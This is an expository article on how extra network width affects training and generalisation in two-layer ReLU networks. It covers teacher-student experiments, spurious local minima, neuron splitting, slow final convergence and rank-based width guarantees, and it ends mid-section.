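# Mild and interpolating over-parameterization: what extra network width does for training and for generalisation

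## Network width, the task and the number of training examples

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs match a set of examples, with the aim of getting correct outputs for new inputs too. Over-parameterization means giving a network more neurons or weights than the task needs. Classical statisticians advise against this because a model with more free parameters than data points can fit chance features of its data as well as the underlying pattern. Yet modern networks often have more weights than training examples, and they often work well.

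Extra neurons can make it easier for training to find weights that fit the examples. They can also improve or worsen the fitted network's performance on new inputs. Researchers disagree about both effects, partly because they count "extra" neurons from different starting points.

### A two-layer network and how it learns

Most of the theory concerns a very simple network, with one layer of neurons between input and output:

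f(x) = Σ a_j max(0, w_j·x), summed over j = 1, …, m

The input x is a list of d numbers, where d is the input dimension. Each term of the sum is one neuron. Neuron j computes the weighted sum w_j·x, applies the function max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero, and multiplies the result by a_j. This function is called ReLU, for rectified linear unit. The w_j are the inner weights and the a_j are the output weights. The number of neurons, m, is the width. Each neuron has d inner weights and one output weight, so the network has m(d+1) weights in all.

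Training starts from random weights and a set of n examples, each an input x_i with its correct output y_i. The training error is the average of (f(x_i) − y_i)² over the n examples. Gradient descent computes how the error changes with each weight, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. The step for w_j is proportional to a_j, so the inner weights of a neuron with a tiny output weight hardly change.

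Test error is the same average over examples not used in training. It estimates the population loss, which is the average over the distribution of inputs. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. A network interpolates the data when it fits every training example exactly. Its training error is then zero, so the gap equals the test error.

*Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (E, Ma and colleagues, 2020) explains why the gap is hard to bound. For a function chosen in advance, the average error over n random examples typically lies within about 1/√n of the population average. This sampling argument fails for a trained network because training chooses the network using those same examples.

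### Minima, saddles and teachers

The loss can be pictured as a height above the space of weight settings. A global minimum is a setting with the lowest loss anywhere. At a local minimum, no nearby setting has lower loss. A bad local minimum, which many papers call spurious, is a local minimum that is not global. The gradient is also zero at a saddle point, but some direction from it leads downhill. Gradient descent can end at a bad local minimum, whereas saddle points mostly slow it down. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) note in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* that, in the networks they study, saddles often slow training without affecting where it ends up.

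A local minimum is bad if its loss is higher than the lowest possible loss, which can be determined in the teacher–student setting. There, a fixed network with k neurons (the teacher) labels the inputs, and a second network of width m (the student) trains on those labels. If m is at least k, the student can copy the teacher and leave its remaining neurons at zero, so the lowest possible loss is zero and every local minimum with positive loss is bad.

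Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied a version in which every output weight equals 1, the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and the student minimises the population loss directly:

F(w_1, …, w_m) = E[½(Σ max(0, w_j·x) − Σ max(0, v_i·x))²]

Here the v_i are the teacher's k weight vectors and E is the average over all inputs. For Gaussian inputs this average has an exact formula, so neither the proofs nor the experiments need sampled inputs.

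### Frozen features and lazy training

The random-feature model is the same two-layer network with its inner weights fixed at their random starting values, so training changes only the output weights. The output is linear in those weights, so the squared loss has no bad local minima. But because the inner weights are fixed, the neurons cannot adapt to the task.

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) compares a network's path during training with the path of its linear approximation around the starting weights. The two paths always agree at first. Training is lazy if they stay close until the end. The inner weights then barely move, and a two-layer network behaves like a random-feature model even though all its weights are trained. In the opposite case, feature learning, the inner weights move far enough to pick out the directions in the input that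 matter.

### Three numbers to compare with the width

The target width, k, is the smallest number of neurons that can express the function to be learned, so it does not depend on the number of training examples. In a teacher–student experiment, k is known. For photographs or text it is unknown, so calling a network "wider than the task requires" is an assumption about the task.

The parameter threshold is the width m at which the number of weights, m(d+1), equals the number of training examples, n, so the threshold is m = n/(d+1). Well below this width, the network has too few weights to match arbitrary labels.

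The sample count, n, is the number of training examples. A network of width n has n output weights, so even a random-feature model of this width has one adjustable number per label. A general theorem guarantees that, for any labels, some network of this width fits them.

Mild over-parameterization means that the network width m is greater than the target width k but less than the number of training examples n. Interpolating over-parameterization means that m is at least n.

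For example, with n = 200 training examples of d = 19 coordinates each and a teacher with a single neuron (k = 1), the parameter threshold is 200/20 = 10 neurons.

| Width m | Weights | Weights per example | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.1 | equal to the target width |
| 10 | 200 | 1 | mild, at the parameter threshold |
| 30 | 600 | 3 | mild |
| 150 | 3,000 | 15 | mild |
| 200 | 4,000 | 20 | interpolating |
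| 2,000 | 40,000 | 200 | interpolating |

Widths 30 and 150 both count as mild over-parameterization, but Ma, Wu and E (2020) trained networks of both widths in *The Quenching-Activation Behavior of the Gradient Descent Dynamics* and found that they behave quite differently.

Networks too narrow to be called "interpolating" may still be able to fit every training example. The network of width 30 has three weights per example and may well fit all 200. If the labels come from the one-neuron teacher without noise, even a single neuron can fit them perfectly. Arbitrary labels, including random ones, are a harder test.

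Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020) give an explicit construction for that test in *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks*, using neurons that also have an adjustable offset. The construction passes a hyperplane through d of the examples, then uses four ReLU neurons to produce a function that has the right value on those d examples and is zero on all the others. Repeating this batch by batch fits the whole set with 4⌈n/d⌉ neurons, provided no hyperplane contains more than d of the points. In the example that is 11 batches and 44 neurons, less than a quarter of the sample count. Width 30 is too small for this guarantee, but counting weights does not rule out a fit at that width. The construction shows only that suitable weights exist, not that gradient descent finds them.

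Once the width reaches the number of training examples, n, fitting no longer requires the inner weights to move. Fitting arbitrary labels is already possible at a smaller width, within a small factor of the parameter threshold.

### What authors mean by "mild"

The literature does not use "over-parameterization" consistently. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, use it for a student with as few as one or two more neurons than its teacher. In the example, that would be a width of 2 or 3, far below the parameter threshold. Their definition ignores n, which is natural for work on the population loss, where n is infinite. Huang and colleagues also define over-parameterization relative to the teacher, but warn that practitioners usually mean having many parameters compared with the available data.

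Ma and colleagues define the regimes by the number of training examples, n. They call a network under-parameterized when its width m is below n/(d+1), highly over-parameterized when m is much larger than n, and mildly over-parameterized in between. A width of 3 in the example is therefore mildly over-parameterized by Safran and colleagues' definition but under-parameterized by Ma and colleagues' definition. In their review, E, Ma, Wu and Stephan Wojtowytsch use different boundaries, placing the mild regime around n/(d+1) and the highly over-parameterized regime already around n.

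*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape* (Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues, 2023) calls two further width requirements mild. Its main condition for two-layer networks is that there are at least as many inner weights as training examples, md ≥ n, and that the width meets a lower limit that grows with the logarithm of n/d. In the example, md ≥ n requires 11 neurons. For one-dimensional inputs, the paper's theorem requires a width of 2n log(n/ε), where ε is the share of regions of weight space that the theorem leaves uncovered. With 200 training examples and ε at one per cent, that is nearly 4,000 neurons.

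Two more papers widen the range of widths called "mild". Chen, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?*, use the word for widths that grow like a power of the logarithm of n, the number of training examples. In *Achieving Small Test Error in Mildly Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021), the fully connected network needs n + 1 neurons.

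Most of these uses of "mild" make sense because earlier proofs required widths of n² or higher powers of n, and n log n is modest by comparison. But because the word covers such different widths, results about "mild" networks cannot simply be combined. A theorem about a network with one more neuron than the teacher implies nothing about a network with 4,000 neurons and 200 examples, or vice versa. From here on, "mild" means k < m < n and "interpolating" means m ≥ n, whatever word a paper uses.

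### Finding a low loss, and which low loss

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, separates two questions that people often conflate when discussing wide networks: whether training reaches a low training error, and which function it reaches among those that fit the data. The shape of the training loss affects whether training reaches a low error, because gradient descent will probably stop in a bad local minimum if these are everywhere, but will probably reach a low loss if they are rare.

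Many different weight settings achieve a low training loss. E and colleagues discuss a theorem by the mathematician Yaim Cooper that, for networks with smooth activation functions, the settings with zero training error generically form a surface whose dimension is the number of weights minus the number of examples. The theorem does not strictly cover ReLU, which has a kink at zero, but the count gives an idea of the scale. At width 30 in the example, 600 weights and 200 constraints would leave 400 dimensions of freedom. All these solutions agree on the training inputs, but they can differ on other inputs, and some predict very badly. Training error cannot distinguish the good solutions from the bad ones, so the outcome depends on where training started, how large the weights were and when it stopped.

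It is therefore possible to understand fully what extra width does for training and still learn little about what it does for generalisation. Mathematicians have proved that gradient descent drives the training error of extremely wide networks to zero, yet under the usual scaling the trained network predicts no better than a random-feature model. Ma and colleagues conclude that "optimization and generalization are very different issues".

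Much of the work on bad minima uses the population loss, a special case in which the loss being minimised is itself the error on new data. A student with zero population loss computes the same function as its teacher, so all global minima predict equally well. Escaping a bad minimum in this setting does improve predictions. But critics of very wide networks worry that a network will fit a finite sample perfectly and predict badly between the sample points, and this setting leaves out that danger. A proof that extra neurons remove bad minima of the population loss is therefore not evidence for or against it.

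Researchers disagree about how much extra width training needs. Safran and colleagues and Huang and colleagues find that a few neurons beyond the target width turn many bad minima into saddle points or make training much less likely to end in them. But Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* that for one particular three-neuron teacher, bad minima persist at every student width from three upwards. Others argue that guaranteeing that gradient descent succeeds takes far more width than improving the loss landscape. Researchers also disagree about performance on new data. Ma and colleagues hold that, under the usual scaling, networks with widths near or above the number of training examples lose their advantage over random features, while other work finds such widths harmless or even helpful. Chizat and colleagues attribute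 lazy training more to the scale of the model's output than to its width. If they are right, part of the disagreement is about initialisation. Label noise, regularisation (penalties or other methods that restrain the weights) and when training stops can also change the result, and it is a further question which of these regimes describes today's large models.

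## The case that a few extra neurons remove most bad minima

In *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*, Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014) labelled random 150-dimensional inputs with a random two-layer ReLU network of 60 neurons. They then trained networks with 60, 120, 240 and 480 neurons on those labels, using stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. The wider networks converged much faster.

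Worst-case theory gives little reason to expect a few extra neurons to remove most bad minima. As Livni and colleagues explain, finding the weights that best fit a set of examples is NP-hard for a network of fixed size. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn every function that a small two-layer network can express, even if the learner uses a larger network. Extra width can therefore help only on tasks easier than the worst case, and learning a random teacher network from random inputs seems to be one of them.

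The experiment has two gaps. Convergence speed alone does not reveal whether the 60-neuron student was stuck at a bad minimum or merely slow. The smallest increase in width was also a doubling, so the experiment could not show whether a handful of extra neurons would have been enough. (The same paper argues separately that networks as wide as the sample count are easy to fit.)

### How often training gets stuck

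Safran and Shamir counted how often gradient descent failed on the population loss F introduced earlier. The teacher's k weight vectors had length 1 and were at right angles to each other, and the input dimension was also k. For every k up to 20 and every student width m from k to 20, they ran gradient descent 1,000 times from random weights and stopped a run only when the gradient for each neuron was below 10⁻⁹.

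Every run ended with a loss either below 0.001, which Safran and Shamir counted as reaching a global minimum, or above 0.01. The table gives the share of runs that ended at a proven bad minimum.

| Teacher neurons k | Student width k | Student width k + 1 | Student width k + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none | none |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% | none |
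| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | none |
| 17 | 89.7% | 20.9% | none |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% | not run |
| 20 | 94% | not run | not run |

With a 15-neuron teacher, adding one neuron to a 15-neuron student raised its weight count from 225 to 240 and cut the share of runs that got stuck in a bad minimum from 80.3% to 10.1%. With two extra neurons, no run got stuck. For teachers with fewer than six neurons, even students of equal width always seemed to reach a global minimum.

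A student stuck at a bad minimum has still learned most of the teacher's function. At equal width, the average loss at these minima was between 0.02 and 0.033, whereas a student that always predicted the teacher's average output would have a loss of about 1.0 for k = 6 and 3.4 for k = 20. Between one and three per cent of that baseline loss therefore remains at the bad minima, and further training does not remove it.

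In the smallest example, with six teacher neurons and six student neurons, three of the 1,000 runs got stuck at the same minimum, apart from the order of the neurons. Five student neurons nearly match five of the teacher's neurons, each with a weight of 0.99 in the right direction. The sixth should point along the remaining teacher direction, but its weight there is −0.60. Each of the other five also has a weight of 0.31 in that direction, which makes up for much of the missing output.

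### Proving that a stuck run is at a true minimum

A run that stops improving has not necessarily reached a minimum. The gradient is never exactly zero on a computer, and rounding errors could hide a very gentle slope. Safran and Shamir therefore turned each stopping point w into a proof, using three quantities:

- g, an upper bound on the length of the gradient at w
- λ, a lower bound on the curvature at w in any direction. This is the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives
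- B, an upper bound on the third-order change in the loss near w

Together these limit how far the loss can fall. At distance t from w, in any direction u of length 1,

F(w + tu) ≥ F(w) − gt + ½λt² − (B/6)t³

Very close to w, the slope term gt could outweigh the curvature term. A little further out, the curvature term is larger and the cubic term is still small. If 9λ² is at least 25Bg, there is a distance r from w at which the loss is higher than at w in every direction. When g is tiny, r is about 2g/λ.

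The loss is continuous, so it has a lowest point in the ball of radius r around w. The loss is higher on the ball's surface than at its centre, so this point lies inside the ball and is a local minimum. A further bound on how quickly F can change shows that the loss cannot drop to zero within distance r of w, so the minimum is a bad one.

Safran and Shamir computed the bounds with software that guarantees numerical precision. Every stopping point they certified lay within 2 × 10⁻⁶ of a true bad minimum. They failed to certify some points at only three combinations of widths, and at most 2.4% of the runs failed at each.

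Besides the measured frequencies, there is a proof that bad minima exist at equal width for every k from 6 to 20, and with one extra neuron for k = 8 and every k from 10 to 19. Adding input coordinates does not remove them, because padding the weight vectors with zeros gives a minimum of the larger problem. The teacher's weight vectors do not have to be exactly perpendicular either. Random vectors in high dimensions are almost perpendicular, so nearly every random teacher of these sizes has bad minima too.

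The evidence for two extra neurons is weaker. None of the 1,000 runs failed, which rules out failure rates above roughly 0.3% but does not prove that bad minima are absent. Safran and Shamir conjectured that a student sufficiently wider than its teacher has no bad minima.

### How an extra neuron opens a way down

Safran and colleagues explain the improvement by following a bad minimum from a narrower student into a wider one. Take a student at a bad minimum and choose one of its neurons, with weight vector w. Replace that neuron with two neurons whose weight vectors are αw and (1−α)w, where α is between 0 and 1. For every number z,

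max(0, αz) + max(0, (1−α)z) = max(0, z)

so the wider student computes exactly the same function as before. The gradient is still zero as well, because the gradient for each copy equals the gradient for the original neuron.

The two copies are then moved in opposite directions, to αw + εu and (1−α)w − εu, where u is a unit vector and ε is small. The two vectors still add up to w, so the output does not change for inputs on which both copies are active or both are inactive. It changes only for inputs near the boundary w·x = 0 that activate one copy but not the other, and for those the pair's output is always higher than the original neuron's. The move therefore lowers the loss if the student's output near the boundary was too low on average.

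The Hessian makes this precise. The block of second derivatives for the original neuron has the form ½I + H′, where I is the identity matrix. The ½I term is the cost of changing the neuron's own output. H′ depends on the student's error along the boundary, and it is inversely proportional to the length of the neuron's weight vector. After the split:

- the block for the copy αw is ½I + H′/α
- the block for the copy (1−α)w is ½I + H′/(1−α)
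- the block that links the two copies is ½I

The copies move in opposite directions, so the linking block enters twice with a minus sign. The curvature along the push is

uᵀ(½I + H′/α)u + uᵀ(½I + H′/(1−α))u − 2uᵀ(½I)u = uᵀH′u / (α(1−α))

The ½I terms cancel. Since α(1−α) is positive, the curvature has the same sign as uᵀH′u. If H′ has a negative eigenvalue, pushing the copies apart along its eigenvector lowers the loss, so the former minimum becomes a saddle point. Before the split, the curvature along u was ½ + uᵀH′u, which can be positive even when uᵀH′u is negative. The split removes the ½ because two copies can move so that the changes in their outputs almost cancel, which a single neuron cannot do.

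For the six-neuron minimum described above, suppose the inputs have at least seven coordinates, and let u be perpendicular to all the student's and teacher's weight vectors. Putting the published weights into the formula for H′ gives uᵀH′u ≈ −0.05 for each of the six neurons. The curvature for moving one neuron along u is therefore about 0.45. After an even split (α = ½), the curvature along the push is about −0.2.

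At a global minimum, the student's error is zero for every input, so H′ is zero and the network is still at a global minimum after the split. Adding a neuron therefore preserves global minima, while it can destabilise bad ones.

### When the mechanism applies

The argument needs at least one neuron whose H′ has a negative eigenvalue. Safran and colleagues prove that there is one if the student is no wider than the teacher and the lengths of its weight vectors add up to at most k:

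‖w_1‖ + … + ‖w_m‖ ≤ k

The ridge picture suggests why the lengths of the weight vectors matter. A neuron outputs zero on its own boundary, so the student's output there comes only from its other neurons, and longer weight vectors produce more of it. The teacher's vectors have a total length of k. If the student's total is no more than k, its output on the boundary tends to be too low, which is the condition for the extra ridge to help.

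Safran and colleagues could not prove that every bad minimum satisfies this condition. In general they could only bound the total length by km, which is far too weak. They checked the condition numerically for every k from 6 to 100, with student and teacher of equal width. For each k they made 500 ordinary runs and 100 that started with very long weight vectors, whose lengths totalled about 2k². Every minimum they found satisfied the condition, and the total lengths at the widths they plotted clustered just below k. In the six-neuron example, the lengths add up to 5.98.

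At every bad minimum they found in the experiment, the H′ of every neuron had a negative eigenvalue, so splitting any neuron, in any proportion, would have turned the minimum into a saddle.

A wider student may still have bad minima, because the theorem covers only points that come from splitting a narrower student's minimum. Gradient descent starts from random weights and can reach minima that have no narrower counterpart. Safran and Shamir's certified minima with one extra neuron are of this kind. They cannot be split points because they have positive curvature in every direction, while a split point always has a flat direction along which changing α leaves the function unchanged.

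### Minima with several misplaced neurons

Huang and colleagues explain which bad minima remain after the extra neuron is added. They describe a student by the dot products of its weight vectors with each other and with the teacher's. For Gaussian inputs, these numbers determine the loss and the whole path of gradient descent, whatever the input dimension.

They classify bad minima by the number of anti-aligned neurons, meaning student neurons that point away from the teacher neuron they correspond to. The six-neuron example has one. An anti-aligned neuron causes an error, and the other neurons adjust to offset it. The gradient is then zero, so the anti-aligned neuron stays as it is. Each number of anti-aligned neurons has its own loss level, and the final losses of the runs cluster at those levels.

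Huang and colleagues followed 10,000 random starts for students of a 17-neuron teacher. The table shows where the runs ended.

| Anti-aligned neurons | Width 17 | Width 18 | Width 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

Minima with one anti-aligned neuron, where more than a quarter of the runs ended at equal width, disappear when the student has one extra neuron. Huang and colleagues also looked for these minima by solving the equations for a stationary point, and found no stable solution. Minima with two anti-aligned neurons become rare, but the share of runs ending at minima with four rises slightly, from 7.55% to 8.99%. The listed classes account for only 81% of the runs at width 18, and the paper also shows examples with five and six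 anti-aligned neurons at that width.

One extra neuron therefore removes the simplest bad minima but leaves many of the more complicated ones. According to Huang and colleagues, the extra neuron in the remaining minima is part of a new arrangement rather than an inactive addition to an old minimum, so the splitting argument does not apply to them.

A separate test supports the splitting argument where it applies. Huang and colleagues took bad minima from the equal-width case, disturbed the weights slightly and let training continue. The equal-width student returned to the minimum, but it moved away when they added a neuron with zero weights before the same disturbance.

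#### Conflicting figures for the same experiment

The paper reports different success rates for the same widths. In the table of anti-aligned neurons, 59.29% of runs reach the global minimum at width 18 and 99.63% at width 19. In a table comparing training methods, the rates for ordinary gradient descent are 64.18% and 77.50%. In an appendix, 57.50% of runs at width 18 reach the global minimum, 36.88% reach bad minima and 5.62% reach neither.

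These gaps are too large to be due to chance, since the standard error with 10,000 runs is at most half a percentage point. Neither the main text nor the appendices gives a reason. Different stopping times or thresholds for counting a run as successful could produce such gaps. Some runs had not settled, since 5.62% of them were at neither kind of minimum.

The difference at width 19 matters most, because a success rate of 77.50% would mean that training often fails even with two extra neurons. Two other results support the higher figure. Safran and Shamir saw no bad minima in 1,000 runs at the same two widths, which would be almost impossible if more than a fifth of runs got stuck. When Huang and colleagues also trained the output weights, 99.48% of runs reached the global minimum. If the 77.50% was counted correctly, most of the other runs had probably not finished training. Even the higher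 figure leaves 0.36% of runs at bad minima, which is about the smallest rate that 1,000 runs could be expected to detect.

#### How far the result carries over

Training the output weights also changes little at width 18, where 67.91% of runs succeeded, so the benefit does not depend on fixing those weights at 1. It also persists with random teacher vectors in 196 to 784 dimensions, where the loss levels become less distinct but the same groups of minima remain recognisable.

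However, the extra neurons must be able to shrink or to match a teacher neuron jointly with other student neurons. Huang and colleagues ran gradient descent with every student neuron held at a fixed length. With two extra neurons, the lowest loss this reached was about 0.355, because the surplus neurons could not shrink to zero and kept adding unwanted output.

The kind of minima also depends on the activation function. In a few runs with a smooth, S-shaped activation, the minima contained no anti-aligned neurons. These neurons did appear with leaky ReLU, which scales negative inputs down instead of setting them to zero. The classification therefore describes ReLU-like networks, and other networks may get stuck in other ways.

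### When splitting leaves some minima in place

Safran and colleagues found that splitting always produced saddles at the minima they examined. *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2026) shows that splitting does not always produce saddles. Its theorems cover smooth activation functions, a finite training set and trained output weights, so they do not apply directly to the ReLU networks above.

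In the paper's version of splitting, both copies keep the original inner weights w, and the output weight a is divided into αa and (1−α)a. Output weights can be negative, so α can be any number. Every α gives the same function and the same loss, and every such point is stationary. These points form a line in weight space, which the paper calls a stationary plateau.

Whether a point on the line is a minimum depends on a matrix called the inner Hessian:

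G = a Σ (f(x_i) − y_i) σ″(w·x_i) x_i x_iᵀ, summed over the training examples

σ″ is the second derivative of the activation function. Like H′, G measures the effect of bending the neuron's output where the student makes errors. Moving the copies' inner weights by εu/α and −εu/(1−α) cancels the first-order change in the output and leaves a curvature of uᵀGu / (α(1−α)). This is the same formula as in the ReLU case, except that α(1−α) is negative when α is below 0 or above 1.

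For a bad minimum split into two copies, Ding and colleagues' main theorem gives the following outcomes.

| Curvature of G | α between 0 and 1 | α below 0 or above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| positive in every direction | minimum | saddle |
| negative in every direction | saddle | minimum |
| positive in some directions, negative in others | saddle | saddle |

At α = 0 and α = 1, which correspond to adding a neuron with zero output weight, the point is a saddle in all three cases.

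In the first two rows, splitting leaves a mixture of minima and saddles. The extra neuron connects the bad minimum to a saddle at the same loss but does not remove it. Starting from α = ½ in the first row, the weights could move along the flat line to α = 1 and then descend, without the loss increasing at any point. The gradient along the line is zero, so gradient descent alone would not move the weights along it, but random noise in training might.

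Ding and colleagues also identify an exception. If small changes to a neuron's inner weights don't affect its output for any training example, every way of splitting that neuron leaves a minimum. Splitting a neuron at a saddle point always gives another saddle point, so this kind of widening never creates a bad minimum where there was none.

The theorems do not establish how often each case arises. In Safran and colleagues' experiments with Gaussian inputs and orthonormal teachers, every H′ they computed had a negative eigenvalue, which suggests the favourable cases. These papers report no comparable experiments for smooth networks trained on finite data. The claim that one more neuron turns a bad minimum into a saddle is therefore well supported for one family of problems, but for others it is only one of several possible outcomes.

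### Larger teachers need more extra neurons

The number of extra neurons needed to remove most bad minima seems to depend on the size of the teacher. In Safran and Shamir's experiment, one extra neuron almost eliminated failures for a 10-neuron teacher, but nearly half the runs still failed for a 19-neuron teacher. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10,000 runs per setting. With one extra neuron, their failure rates were 1.93% for a 10-neuron teacher, 18.12% for 15 neurons and 51.46% for 19. These rates are mostly higher than Safran and Shamir's but follow the same trend.

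The same pattern may hold for two extra neurons. Huang and colleagues used a 20-neuron teacher and trained students of width 20, 21 and 22 from 1,000 starting points each. More runs escaped high loss with each added neuron, but some still did not at width 22.

Classifying minima by their number of anti-aligned neurons offers an explanation. At k = 17, more than half of all equal-width runs ended with two, three or four anti-aligned neurons. Training has more chances to misplace neurons when the teacher is larger, and a single extra neuron does not remove minima with several misplaced neurons. If this explanation is right, the number of extra neurons must grow with the number that a typical run misplaces.

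The published runs are too small to show how fast the number of extra neurons needed grows with the teacher's width, k. Safran and colleagues went up to k = 100, but only with students of equal width, and the counts with extra neurons stop at a student width of 22. Among these papers, the largest teacher paired with wider students is Livni and colleagues', which had 60 neurons, and the smallest increase they tried was another 60. The growth rate matters because one extra neuron for every ten in the teacher would still be modest compared with the size of most training sets, but a requirement that grew like k² would not.

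For some teachers, no number of extra neurons removes all the bad minima. Zimmermann and colleagues constructed a three-neuron teacher for which bad minima remain at every student width. This counterexample does not settle the conjecture by Safran and colleagues that their results extend from orthonormal teachers to general ones, because that conjecture concerns splitting.

### Extra width makes the last stage slower

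Extra neurons also worsen the shape of the loss around the global minima. When the student has as many neurons as the teacher, each global minimum matches every student neuron to one teacher neuron. There are k! of these minima, one for each ordering of the k neurons, and they are isolated. Safran and colleagues prove that the curvature at each of them is at least ¼ − 1/(2π), or about 0.09, in every direction. The loss is therefore bowl-shaped nearby, and gradient descent converges quickly if it starts close enough.

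With any extra neurons, the global minima form continuous sets. For example, two student neurons can share one teacher neuron v, with weights αv and (1−α)v, and every such split gives the same loss. These flat directions alone would do little harm, but Safran and colleagues prove that arbitrarily close to every global minimum at which no student neuron has zero weight, there are points where the loss curves downwards in some direction. The loss is therefore not convex in any neighbourhood of such a minimum.

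Two weaker properties that often replace convexity in proofs also fail. One requires the gradient to point sufficiently strongly away from the minimum. The other, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, requires that for some fixed c > 0

½‖∇F‖² ≥ c(F − F*)

where F* is the lowest possible loss. It guarantees that the gradient stays large enough, relative to the remaining loss, for the loss to shrink by a constant factor in each step.

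The simplest case shows why the condition fails. Let the teacher have one neuron v of length 1 and the student two neurons, at ½v + εu and ½v − εu, with u perpendicular to v. This applies the push that opened a way out of bad minima to a global minimum. The student's error is confined to a thin ridge along v·x = 0, which has a height of about ε and affects a share of inputs of about ε, so the average squared error is proportional to ε³. For Gaussian inputs, the exact formula gives F ≈ 4ε³/(3π). The gradient is proportional to ε², so its square is proportional to ε⁴. This shrinks faster than F as ε goes to zero, so no fixed c can satisfy the condition.

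By the same calculation, gradient descent with very small steps shrinks ε at a rate proportional to ε², so ε falls like 1/t, where t is the training time (the step size multiplied by the number of steps). The loss then falls like 1/t³. A student with a single neuron has no such direction, and its loss near the minimum falls like e⁻ᵗ. With a step size of 0.1, the two-neuron student on this path needs roughly 12,000 steps to reach a loss of 10⁻⁹, while the one-neuron student needs roughly 200.

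Huang and colleagues' counts are also weak evidence that larger networks converge more slowly. Fewer than 1% of runs failed to settle at a minimum of either kind when student and teacher had equal width, but as much as 6.52% failed when the student had one extra neuron. Slow movement past saddle points could also explain this increase, so the figures do not isolate behaviour near the global minimum.

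Extra neurons help a student reach a low loss, then slow its final approach to zero. The faster convergence reported by Livni and colleagues is therefore consistent with the slowdown. For most purposes this is a good trade. On the two-neuron path, the loss falls below 0.002 within ten units of time, whereas students stuck at the bad minima for larger teachers stay at 0.02 or more however long they train. The slowdown matters mainly for recovering the teacher's weights very precisely or proving a fast rate of convergence.

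The difficult directions are also rare. Safran and colleagues show that when several student neurons share a teacher neuron, the loss is nearly flat only if their displacements from the global minimum cancel out. In most random directions they do not cancel, and the curvature back towards the minimum is positive. Adding small random perturbations to gradient descent should therefore be enough to leave the bad directions. They prove this for starting points close to a global minimum, assuming a slightly stronger curvature bound that they checked numerically but could not prove. They describe a guarantee for general student and teacher widths as largely an open question, and the splitting argument does not ensure that training from random weights will come close to a global minimum.

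## The case that a guarantee needs far more width

The experiments that support adding a few extra neurons use a known teacher, Gaussian inputs and effectively infinitely many examples. In practice the number of examples is finite and the target width k is unknown, so theorists who want a guarantee for any dataset express the required width m, or number of weights, in terms of the sample count n.

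The required width must depend to some extent on n, because networks well below the parameter threshold cannot fit arbitrary labels. The open question is how far above that threshold the width must be to guarantee that training succeeds.

### One neuron per example

Livni and colleagues give the simplest guarantee. List the output of every hidden neuron on every training example in a matrix Z with m rows and n columns:

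Z_ji = σ(w_j·x_i)

Here σ is the activation function. The network's outputs on the n examples are a sum of the rows of Z, weighted by the output weights a_j. With the inner weights fixed, as in a random-feature model, the squared loss is convex in the output weights, so it is easy to minimise. If Z also has rank n, every list of n labels is a weighted sum of its rows. Some choice of output weights then fits the labels exactly and gives zero loss, the lowest value that the whole network could reach. A matrix of rank n needs at least n rows, so the argument requires m ≥ n.

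Three ReLU neurons and three examples with two coordinates each are enough to show this:

| Inner weights | Output on (1, 0) | Output on (0, 1) | Output on (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The three rows are linearly independent. For any labels y₁, y₂, y₃, the output weights y₃ − y₂, y₂ and y₁ + y₂ − y₃ give an exact fit. For example, if the labels are 1, 1 and 0, the weights are −1, 1 and 2.

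If the third neuron's inner weights are changed to (1, 1), its outputs become 1, 1 and 2. This row is the sum of the other two, so the rank falls to two. The network can then fit the labels only if y₃ = y₁ + y₂. For labels of 1, 1 and 0, the average squared error cannot go below 4/9 unless the inner weights change.

Livni and colleagues assume that random inner weights will usually give full rank. Li, Ding and Sun (2018), in *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks*, prove it for a class of smooth activations that includes the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If all the examples differ in at least one coordinate, the set of inner weights that give a lower rank has zero volume. The determinant of an n-by-n block of Z is an analytic function of the inner weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. They then show that it is not zero everywhere.

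The result does not carry over to ReLU, which is not analytic. In the example, a neuron whose two inner weights are both negative outputs zero on all three inputs, and it still does after small changes to those weights. If the inner weights are Gaussian, three ReLU neurons give rank three only about a third of the time, while ten do so more than 99% of the time.

The rank argument shows that a global minimum is easy to compute when the network is wide enough, but it leaves out what training the inner weights could contribute. Livni and colleagues stress that networks of this size "will overfit in any reasonable scenario", a prediction about new data that the rank argument does not cover.

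### Bad minima exist at every width

The rank argument rules out bad local minima wherever Z has rank n, but some could still exist at the exceptional weights where its rank is lower. A classical theorem for sigmoid networks went further and stated that every local minimum is global once m ≥ n. Ding, Li and Sun (2019) proved this theorem false in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*.

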